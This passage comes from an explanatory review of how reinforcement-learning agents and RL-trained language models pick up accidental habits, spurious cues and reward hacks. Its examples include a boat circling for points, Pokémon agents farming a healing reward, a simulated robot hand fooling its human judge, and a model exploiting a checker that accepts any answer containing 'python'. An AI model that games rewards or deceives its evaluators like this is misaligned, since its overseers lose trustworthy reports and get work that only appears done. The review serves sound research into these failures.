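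Suau calculated the values for his version of Key2Door, where the agent can see whether it has the key but might learn to ignore it. Opening the door with the key gives 1 point and reaching it without the key gives 0. The table shows what happens when the agent moves right from the last cell before the door.

| Chance of making the best move | Visits without the key | Return with key | Return without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
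|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 1 | 0 | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 1.8% | 1 | 0 | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | Under 0.1% | 1 | 0 | +0.006 | −0.994 |

If the agent learns from raw returns, every success counts as 1, even when success is routine, and a failure counts as 0, which produces no update. Successive batches therefore keep strengthening the rule "in this cell, go right" without teaching the agent to check for the key. If the agent learns from advantages instead, a success in the last row has a weight close to 0, while a single failure would have a weight more than a hundred times as large, with the opposite sign.

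With both PPO and REINFORCE, the agents that Suau trained on advantages coped with altered versions of all three grid worlds, while those he trained on raw action values did poorly. This is consistent with the earlier result that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The two kinds of update agree on average over unlimited play, but a real batch may contain no failures, and then the size of the update for each success determines how far the policy moves.

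The programming detail is normalisation, which most versions of PPO use to rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a batch contains only visits to the last cell with the key, with 90% of moves to the right and 10% to the left. Rescaling raises the advantage of moving right from 0.006 to 0.33, so routine successes become influential again. When Suau switched normalisation on, the agents failed in the altered environments, which supports his explanation of the earlier PPO results.

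Larger batches partly substitute for advantages. They helped agents that learned from raw action values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

The T-Maze results suggest a second reason why advantages help. Agents trained on raw values settled on one path per colour, while agents trained on advantages kept using several. An agent that varies its route can't infer the colour from its location, so the false cue may never have become reliable enough to replace the signal. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of reweighting rare cases.

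Suau tested advantages only in three environments designed to produce the problem, and he makes no claim about complex games. His formula also assumes the agent measures returns at least partly from actual play. If a network predicts them from location alone, the predictions ignore the same information as the policy.

### Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

In the mazes, the agent's own routine makes the cue reliable, whereas in the Atari game Pong, the game's programming does. The computer-controlled opponent constantly moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height roughly matches the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can learn to position their own paddle by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In ordinary play, this usually puts them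 in the right place to return the ball.

They tested this with two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays normally but is invisible. Agents that had scored well in ordinary Pong often failed even to reach the ball, which was still visible. In the other, called the lazy-enemy version, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. This makes the game no harder, since the ball moves as before and the opponent is at best equally good, but it removes the cue when the agent needs it.

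*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) applies the same approach to other Atari games through a toolkit called HackAtari. The games' source code is not public, so the toolkit changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. Some changes simplify the rules and others recolour or hide objects. The researchers chose simplifications that do not lower human players' scores, so a fall in an agent's score can't be explained just by the task becoming harder.

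However, a fall in score does not prove that the agent relied on a particular shortcut. An unfamiliar picture can disrupt a neural network for other reasons, and the 2025 paper warns that a drop may reflect a general inability to adapt. Stronger evidence comes from Pong agents that could not use the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues built agents that first list the objects on the screen, then calculate relations such as the distance between two of them, and then choose an action with a decision tree. A person can read the tree and delete any relation. When the researchers removed the opponent's paddle from the distance relations, the agents had to rely on the ball, which corrected their failure in the altered games.

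Researchers often make importance maps, also called saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice. These maps had not revealed the problem in Pong, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. They show that the opponent's paddle matters to the agent, but not whether the agent uses it to place shots or to locate the ball.

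Such maps work better if the false cue has no legitimate use. For *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers added a strip of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed the move an expert agent would probably make. They trained one group of networks to predict the expert's moves with these hints, and a control group to do so with random hints. In all three games they tried, the maps clearly distinguished the two groups. But the researchers already knew where the false cue was and that no sound policy would need it.

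### Sonic and the timer

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a cue in *Sonic the Hedgehog* nearly as irrelevant as the hint pixels. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarded them for moving right, and tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and other parts of the background.

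Two follow-up experiments tested what the maps suggested. In the first, the agent saw only the scoreboard but still learned to reach a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the target the researchers set for agents that saw the whole screen. If a game always starts the same way and responds identically to the same moves, an agent can play it from memory, using the scoreboard's timer to tell which move comes next.

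In the second experiment, Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle throughout training. Scores on the new levels rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so chance is unlikely to explain both gains. But the gains are small compared with the training score of 5,000, even allowing for the different starting positions in the test levels. The scoreboard was one of several things the agents had learned too specifically.

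The timer and the clouds became reliable cues for different reasons. Suau and colleagues count the timer as a case of policy confounding, which they illustrate with an agent that crosses a grid by a fixed route. After ten steps the agent is always in the same cell, so it can choose each move from the clock alone. If it sometimes paused or took another route, the clock would no longer indicate its position. The clouds move backwards whenever the character moves forwards, so they track progress within a level however the agent plays. Varying the agent's behaviour would therefore make the timer less reliable but wouldn't affect the clouds. The agent could learn that a particular cloud is irrelevant only from levels with different backgrounds.

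### An agent that learned to follow an expert

A cue can also be another player. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a DeepMind experiment in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed at random between episodes. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order to help the agent learn from others. The trained agent followed the bot and usually got the order right on its first attempt.

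The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it too, losing more and more reward. The agent could observe its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake and explore for the correct order. But following the expert had been rewarding in training, so the agent had little reason to learn when to stop.

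In another test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. With the anti-expert, it still navigated a landscape full of obstacles and reached the spheres efficiently, so they classify that case as goal misgeneralisation rather than a general breakdown. This competence brought its score well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

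This failure appeared in an agent from earlier work on learning by imitation, and Shah and colleagues stress that they did not design it. The T-Maze, in contrast, was built to produce a failure.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Larger samples weaken accidental reinforcement, but not a correlation that holds throughout training. In Pong, the position of the opponent's paddle predicts where the ball is, and the expert visits the spheres in the correct order. The paddle would still predict the ball's position in a million more games against the same opponent, and the false cues that agents learned in *Spurious Tool Use* would still hold in more prompts of the same kind.

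Song and colleagues show this mathematically in a simple control problem, where the agent chooses each action as a weighted sum of the numbers it observes. Some of these numbers have the same meaning in every level, while others encode the same information differently in each level. With only one training level, the agent can take a share α of its decision from the stable numbers and 1 − α from the level-specific ones. Every value of α gives the same perfect score in that level, but only α = 1 works in a new one.

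These solutions fit the training data equally well, so the learning method determines which one the agent learns. In a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent from a random start can't remove the part of the solution that depends on the level's code. In their simulations, the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features, so four times as many features would roughly double the loss. Adding layers to the network reduced the loss, even though the extra layers did not let the network represent any new policy.

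More varied training data can keep an agent from pursuing objects that no longer help it. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a grid game in which collecting an apple earns 1 point and colliding with a monster loses 1 point. A shield earns no points itself but destroys one monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

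As an agent improves, it sometimes encounters the variety of situations that its earlier training lacked. In another of the paper's games, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At first the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster is always better. As it improves, it strips most of its environments bare and earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to leave some trees standing. It can recover only if the trees grow back at least occasionally. In runs where the researchers let the rate of regrowth fall to zero, the agent cut down the last tree and could never earn reward again.

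## Reports from game development: telling accidental habits from reward hacking

When a trained agent behaves oddly, game developers rarely run controlled experiments to find out why. They usually guess at the cause, change the training and check whether the behaviour stops. Ubisoft's developers ran into both accidental reinforcement and reward hacking on the *Roller Champions* project mentioned earlier.

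### Credit for a teammate's goal

In *Roller Champions*, two teams of three skate around an oval arena. A team must carry the ball past a series of checkpoints before it can score, and it can lose all that progress with one mistake. According to *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, the reward was 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for passing a checkpoint and 2 for each point scored. Every player on the team received the full reward, and every opponent received a penalty.

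If each of the six players is equally likely to cause a goal, five-sixths of the goal rewards and penalties an agent receives result from what another player did. But the learning rule reinforces or discourages the agent's own recent actions. Sharing the reward still makes sense because it gives a player a reason to pass and defend. To average out the luck, the developers used the larger batches described earlier.

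They also masked impossible actions. At each decision, an agent picks one of nine actions, such as braking, jumping or throwing, and one of eleven directions. A player without the ball can't throw it, but if the agent could choose "throw" anyway and a teammate then scored, the update would make that useless choice more likely. Masking sets the probability of impossible actions to zero, so the agent never samples them and they never get credit. Possible but irrelevant actions, such as a jump at the far end of the arena while a teammate scores, can still get credit.

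The developers call masking "imperative to overcoming superstition". Before they introduced it, training was unstable, and agents that received penalties eventually stopped doing anything at all. Superstition could explain this, but acting may really have led to more penalties, since a clumsy skater who takes the ball may soon lose it to an opponent. To find out, the developers could have replayed many saved moments, with one agent standing still in half of the replays and following an earlier, active policy in the rest. Equal penalties would point to superstition, whereas fewer penalties for standing still would mean the agent had correctly learned that acting led to more of them.

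They don't report such a comparison, or any runs that tested masking or batch size separately. Masking may have helped simply by leaving the agents fewer actions to try. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes masking as helping to keep training stable.

### A bonus for skating on the wall

The same developers wanted their agents to skate on the arena's walls, so they added a small bonus for it. Only the player with the ball could earn the bonus, which rose with height to a maximum of 0.003. The agents learned to collect it and stopped trying to score. A bonus for passing the ball had the same effect.

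The bonus stops if the skater comes down from the wall, so the skating does earn the points. It is reward hacking because it replaced the game that the developers wanted the agents to play. It is less clear whether skating earned more than scoring would have. A one-point goal gives as much reward as receiving the maximum bonus 667 times, and agents with the ordinary rewards learned to score in about 15 seconds. The developers say the agents skated on the wall because the bonus was more immediate. If the agents gave up a larger reward for a quicker one, they had also fallen into a greed trap, like the Invest agents that at first avoided the bankers.

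The final system rewarded only checkpoints and goals. The agents still used the walls and passed the ball, for instance to get around opponents.

Another habit was harder to diagnose. In earlier versions, all the players on a team tended to skate together throughout the match, which could easily have been a superstition. The developers suspected the draft rule, which gave extra speed to anyone skating in another player's wake. After they weakened the rule, later agents spread out. Weakening the rule was close to an intervention, and the result supports their guess, because a useless habit shouldn't depend on the draft rule. But they may have changed other things between versions. A difference in training time could also explain the contrast, since agents in this project clumped together after 12 million training steps and used the whole arena by 20 million.

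### Loops that pay

CoastRunners, the boat-racing game mentioned earlier, gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean good racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

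The intervention test clearly identifies the circling as reward hacking, because a boat that stops circling stops scoring, and one that leaves to finish the race ends up with fewer points. (The 20% gap is not a fair measure of skill, since the human players were presumably trying to win the race.) The fires and collisions may be unavoidable when circling at speed, or they may be habits that lower the score too little for training to remove. To find out, a researcher would have to prevent them while letting the boat keep circling.

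*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) documents a loop more fully. In Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game, the player travels, collects creatures and sends them into battle. The researchers trained agents with PPO and gave them 2 points for each event, such as winning a battle against a trainer or completing a step of a quest. They also gave points for regained health, including 2.5 for restoring one creature from nothing to full. Healing could therefore earn more points than progress, and an agent could repeat it, unlike a quest step.

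When the agents started with a creature called Bulbasaur, they learned to seek out wild bats in a cave. Bulbasaur and the bats can drain health from each other, so the battles went on almost endlessly and the agents kept earning the reward for healing. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agents took it to a Pokémon Center, where creatures recover, and collected the reward again.

| Agents starting with Bulbasaur | Average number of heals | Reached the next city |
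|---|---|---|
| With the healing reward | 399 | 0% |
| Without the healing reward | 9 | 26% |

Pleines and colleagues trained five agents under each condition, a comparison that the Roller Champions and CoastRunners reports lack. The comparison is good evidence that the healing reward led to the behaviour, but it would not rule out superstition on its own, because a habit that the healing reward had strengthened by accident would also fail to form without that reward. The game's rules and the reward formula do rule it out, because draining a bat restores health and the formula rewards restored health.

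In three other set-ups, the agent found a different loop in at least one of the five runs, fighting wild creatures near its home town and returning to the player's mother, who healed its team. Runs of the same set-up differed only in their random seed, so a behaviour that appears in only some runs can still be a hack. Variation between seeds makes accidental reinforcement more plausible only if the behaviour has no effect on the reward.

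None of these cases shows how common either failure is. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, from existing lists and contributions. People are more likely to contribute striking examples, such as a burning boat that beats human players, than minor ones, such as a skater with a useless hop on a winning team. The Roller Champions developers mention superstition twice, but the only superstitious habit they describe is that of the agents that did nothing.

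### How an accident becomes an exploit

A hack, like a superstition, usually starts by accident. An agent that learns to circle a lagoon for points begins with random moves and first hits the targets there by chance. The learning rule then makes the preceding actions more likely, just as it would if the points had come from a timer. Unlike a superstition, though, a hack brings in more reward when the agent repeats it, so the two develop differently.

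The two-action agent from the earlier worked example makes the difference measurable. If p is the probability of the habit and there is no baseline, the gap between the two actions' scores changes on average by

2α · p(1 − p) · (reward for the habit − reward for the alternative)

in each round. Suppose one early accident has raised p to 73%, as a single rewarded jump did in that example. The last column of the table gives the number of rounds after which this average change adds up to as much as the typical random drift, if the step size α is small enough for p to stay near 73%.

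| Reward for the habit | Reward for the alternative | Average change in the gap per round | Rounds until it matches the random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | +0.079α | About 140 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 0.95 | 1 | −0.020α | About 2,000 |

The habit in the first row is a hack if the designer didn't want it, and training soon strengthens it. The habit in the second row is a harmless superstition, and only luck strengthens or weakens it. The habit in the third row reduces the agent's reward by 5%, but training corrects it so weakly that it can last for a long time.

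A developer can tell a hack from a harmless habit by saving a half-trained agent and continuing its training several times with different seeds. A hack should strengthen in most of the copies, while a harmless habit should strengthen in some and fade in others. This test is less reliable with the fast-committing update rules described earlier, which can lock a useless habit into many of the copies.

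Small, frequent rewards make it easier for an agent to find a hack by accident. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* notes that algorithms such as PPO do very well when rewards are frequent and the main difficulty is reacting quickly, but have trouble when a game requires planning more than a few seconds ahead. A boat that moves at random will probably hit a target long before it completes a course, so training can reinforce hitting targets before it can reinforce finishing the race.

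A superstition could also lead an agent to a hack. A boat that had learned by chance to veer off course would reach the lagoon more often and have more opportunities to discover the targets there. OpenAI does not describe how its agent first reached the lagoon, so this is only a possibility. A hack can also become as useless as a superstition, if a developer removes the bonus it exploited. If the behaviour doesn't reduce the agent's reward, an agent that continues training from its old policy may keep it. A developer who saw only the new version of the game could easily mistake the former hack for a superstition.

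### Reading a purpose into a habit

An observer can mistake a useless habit for purposeful behaviour. The Roller Champions report includes a picture of a skater jumping high near the goal while the other team can score. The developers call this goal tending, and they may be right, since a jumping player might block a throw. But an agent that had picked up the habit by chance would look the same in a picture. If it jumped like that at the far end of the arena, people would probably call it a glitch. A developer could check by replaying the situation many times, keeping the skater on the ground in half of the replays, and comparing how often the other team scores with and without the jumping.

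In a more subtle example, the Pokémon agents consistently picked Charmander when they could choose their first creature, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, the first major opponent. Pleines and colleagues attribute this to Charmander standing closest. Reaching Squirtle takes one more button press and reaching Bulbasaur takes two, and the agent receives a reward as soon as it picks any of them. Someone watching might instead conclude that the agents preferred fire creatures or had a plan for later in the game.

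The discount factor of 0.997 makes that one press important. Receiving 2 points one step later reduces the agent's discounted return by 0.006 points. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, and 2 points that arrive 3,000 steps from now are worth about 0.00024. Saving one button press therefore adds about 25 times as much to the discounted return as the event reward for beating Brock. The choice isn't a superstition, because it increases the discounted return, but it also doesn't show that the agent prefers Charmander. Pleines and colleagues inferred this explanation from the rewards, and swapping the creatures' positions would test it.

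People can also dismiss useful behaviour as a pointless habit. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* describes an earlier agent that the programmer Peter Whidden trained on the same game. It always took the same route from its home town to the first wild creature. The route seemed pointless until Whidden realised that its exact series of button presses guaranteed a catch with a single throw.

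Pleines and colleagues explain that this works because the game's random events depend on the player's input. That dependence also complicates the intervention test. A researcher can't remove one step of the route and hold the luck fixed, because the missing button press changes the random events that follow. A single replay could make almost any step look essential, so the researcher has to compare average results over many altered routes.

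Changing an agent's surroundings gives better evidence of its goal than watching its usual behaviour. If someone moved the three targets in the CoastRunners lagoon, a boat that steered towards targets would follow them to their new positions, while a boat that had only learned a route would keep circling where the targets used to be.

### Choosing a remedy

Fixing a reward hack requires changing the reward. A larger batch would only help the agent learn the hack more reliably, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

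Designers who want to keep a bonus for progress can make it potential-based. They assign a number Φ to every state, such as the boat's distance along the course, and pay the agent for changes in that number:

bonus = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Without discounting (γ = 1), a boat that circles the lagoon and returns to its starting point loses as much as it gains, so the lap earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that other kinds of bonus can change which policy is best, and give the CoastRunners targets as an example. The wall-skating bonus had the same weakness because it rewarded the agent for being high on the wall, instead of rewarding it for climbing and penalizing it for coming down.

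OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human players, who would nearly all try to finish the race, or asking people to rate the agent's play. It thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. But agents can exploit human ratings too. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it.

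Removing a reward can also remove useful behaviour. Without the healing reward, the Pokémon agents almost never visited a Pokémon Center. When a player's whole team faints, the game sends the player back to the last Center visited, or home if there was none. These agents' whole team fainted about nine times per game on average, and each time they had to walk back from their home town.

The remedy for a superstition is better credit assignment or more varied experience. Changing the reward helps if the habit then lowers the agent's total reward, but otherwise the agent may pick up a different habit. In a team game, the developer could also reward each player only for its own contribution, which would greatly reduce accidental credit. However, rewards for individual acts are easy to exploit, as the passing bonus in *Roller Champions* showed.

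## Experiments with language models trained by reinforcement

Language models learn from much the same policy-gradient updates as game-playing agents. A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and each response is an episode of hundreds or thousands of actions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer in the response and usually gives 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

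A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an irrelevant aside in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The nineteen useless decisions in the earlier door example got credit in the same way.

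### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, by giving each answer a 50% chance of a reward of 1, regardless of its content. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table shows how much its accuracy rose with this reward and with four others.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
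|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers still provides some information, because many of those answers are close to the right one, while a reward decided by a coin toss provides none. Changing the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% still produced gains of 15 to 20 points. When the chance was zero, training produced no change, because identical rewards make every advantage zero.

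The coin toss did little for other model families. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat, and Llama models improved little or got worse.

Random rewards can strengthen something a model already does, though they can't teach it which answers are right. Before training, 65% of the Qwen model's answers contained Python code, which the model could not run. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to the model's accuracy, nearly half of the total gain.

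Strengthening a habit can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the habit. When Shao and colleagues made the Qwen model begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The coin-toss reward meets the strict condition for accidental reinforcement, because no change to an answer affects its chance of a reward. But chance alone should strengthen the Python habit in some runs and weaken it in others, so something else must explain a steady rise.

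### Three explanations for the gain

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where the gain comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | A limit on the size of updates favours tokens that are already likely | No steady gain without the limit |
| Contamination | The model saw the test questions in earlier training and recalls the answers | No gain on new questions |
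| Model strength | Random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct | Gains for any model that is strong on its training questions |

Clipping is a safeguard that GRPO takes from PPO. It stops training from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a fifth within a batch, and from lowering it further once it has fallen by a fifth. A probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth, because it would exceed 100%. Clipping therefore never limits how far it rises, but can stop it from falling further once it reaches 72%. Over many random rewards, likely tokens gain probability on balance. This resembles committal behaviour, because the model does more of what it already does often.

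Shao and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in accuracy and Python use over 650 steps. Accuracy rose or fell by chance with different random seeds, as expected from accidental reinforcement. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but give clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

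Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with similar settings and saw nearly the opposite. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Since unclipped runs drift at random, a handful of them could show either a rise or a fall in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the ordinary part is random and largely cancels over many updates. Its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, whereas the total of a push that always points the same way grows in proportion to the number of updates. A steady push one-seventeenth as large would catch up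 after about 17², or 289, updates.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite evidence of contamination from a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On uncontaminated questions, only correct rewards gave the Qwen model stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch Qwen2.5 models from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

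Results on AIME, an American maths competition, fit this explanation. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The competition has only 30 questions a year, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

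However, contamination can't easily explain all the evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy when someone changes the numbers in familiar problems, so it has learned more than a list of answers. Chen and colleagues also obtained gains from random rewards with a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger model. But they report that both the original Llama model and the stronger model showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, which weakens this evidence.

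### Does a stronger model benefit more?

Chen and colleagues' own explanation concerns how much credit random rewards take away from correct answers. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the average loss is

n(G − n) / G

where credit means reward above the group average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model should therefore suffer less. The random fluctuations around this average also shrink, which would make training steadier.

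One problem with the formula is that it gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct, so a very weak model should be as well protected as a strong one. Chen and colleagues partly answer this by showing that as a model gets stronger, less of the loss comes from cases where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones. A more serious problem is that the average loss equals all the credit that correct rewards would have given the correct answers, so random rewards give them no net credit on average, however strong the model is. The formula therefore helps explain why strong models are more stable, but not what raises their accuracy.

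The experiments do show a link between a model's strength and how it responds to training. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. Two stronger models trained on the same questions improved steadily at first.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the effect of the answers' strength from the effect of the model that learns from them. They took two saved versions of an OLMo2 model, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it began training on more specialised material. Each version wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, and the researchers attached random rewards. Both versions then trained on each set of answers with the same rewards, in 16 runs for each combination of model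 and answer set.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version that trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers, even though the same wrong answers had been rewarded by chance. The number of such errors can't explain the difference between the two versions. Memorised test answers are also an unlikely cause, because the problems were newly generated.

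Luck strongly affects the averages. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The fourth row is better evidence, because its average gain would still be nearly 12 points without its best run.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised accuracy on real questions from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout. The instruction apparently prompted useful habits that chance rewards could strengthen. Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how far further training can improve a model from its current state, and they propose measuring it with random rewards. The concept describes which models can benefit, but it doesn't identify the step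 in the update that favours useful habits over harmful ones.

Part of the original gain may also reflect a low starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. By that standard, the coin-toss reward looks less impressive, since it took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about 71%, only 6 points more than the single sentence about Python did.

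Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the cause of the gains is still unsettled, because the competing experiments used different prompts, clipping and models. They also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The explanations could each be partly right, since clipping might strengthen whatever a model already does while its earlier training determines whether that behaviour is useful.

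### Noisy rewards and exploitable ones

Rewards in practice are rarely pure coin tosses, but automatic checkers do make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi summarise the effect of random mistakes with one number:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected)

A checker's J is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than a coin toss. In theory, learning slows in proportion to J, because lucky rewards cancel out and the smaller remaining signal still favours correct answers. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, leaving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Other models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although in theory the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

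A checker's mistake is far more harmful when the model can trigger it. In another experiment in the review, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% when trained with a sound checker. This is reward hacking, since writing the word really did raise the reward.

### A tag that triggers web searches

A model can also learn to take a useful action at the wrong time. *Spurious Tool Use* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical. The model could search the web or run Python code. In each training run, the researchers added an irrelevant tag, such as a label that looked like an entry in a web index, to every question of one kind. They then gave the trained model the same maths questions with and without the tag.

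The web-index label had the largest effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised the number of searches per 100 questions from 0.9 to 40.1. Accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a reward based only on the final answer would do little to discourage the extra searches.

The effect depended on how reliably the tag accompanied factual questions. The next table gives results for a different tag, an instruction to mark the final answer in a particular way.

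| Share of tagged training questions that were factual | Rise in search rate on harder maths questions, in points | Rise on GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The drop between 80% and 70% suggests a threshold, but each row comes from a single run of 30 training steps. More runs might show a gradual decline, or a threshold somewhere else.

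Attaching tags that suggested programming to the maths questions did not produce a similar rise in the use of Python on factual questions. The model's accuracy on the maths task stayed at about 45% to 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. To check whether the wording of the tags was responsible, the researchers swapped them. Programming tags on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, and search tags on maths questions had no clear effect on the use of Python. A strong link between a tag and a tool therefore seems to require both that the model has learned to use the tool and that the tag's meaning suits it.

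This is a learned cue rather than accidental reinforcement. Searching earned reward in training because it helped the model answer factual questions, and the tag correctly marked those questions. The model went wrong when the tag appeared elsewhere, just as the agents did when they ran to the right-hand end of a level after the coin had moved. Adding tagged maths questions to the training set would correct the mistake by breaking the link between the tag and factual questions.

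The researchers removed the unnecessary searches with a penalty of 0.5 points for each unnecessary tool call. The increase caused by the tags fell to 0.3 points or less, and the model's accuracy on maths did not fall. However, the penalty relies on another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether a call is necessary. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved answers containing only a colon, so a model that trained for longer might learn to fool the judge instead of choosing its tools better.

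The test on maths questions is also fairly easy to pass. The penalised model almost never searched on them, with or without the tag, which is the right behaviour. A harder test would use factual questions without the tag, to check whether the model still searches when it needs to.

### False links in an agent's memory

An agent can act on a false link even if its weights never change. Many language-model agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve the ones that look relevant to a new task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines what happens when those records contain misleading associations, which it divides into three types.

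In the first case, something in the records causes both the memory and the correct action. When an agent has to heat an object, for example, the task brings up memories that mention a microwave and also makes going to the microwave the correct action. The agent may then go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, even if the new task doesn't involve heating.

The second type works the same way, except that the records don't include the common cause. For example, a user's unstated preference might affect both what the agent stores and what it should do.

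The third type comes from how an agent selects what to store. Suppose it records an attempt only if it used the right tool or finished unusually quickly. Every slow attempt in its memory must then have used the right tool, so slowness appears to be linked to choosing the right tool, although the two may be unrelated across all attempts.

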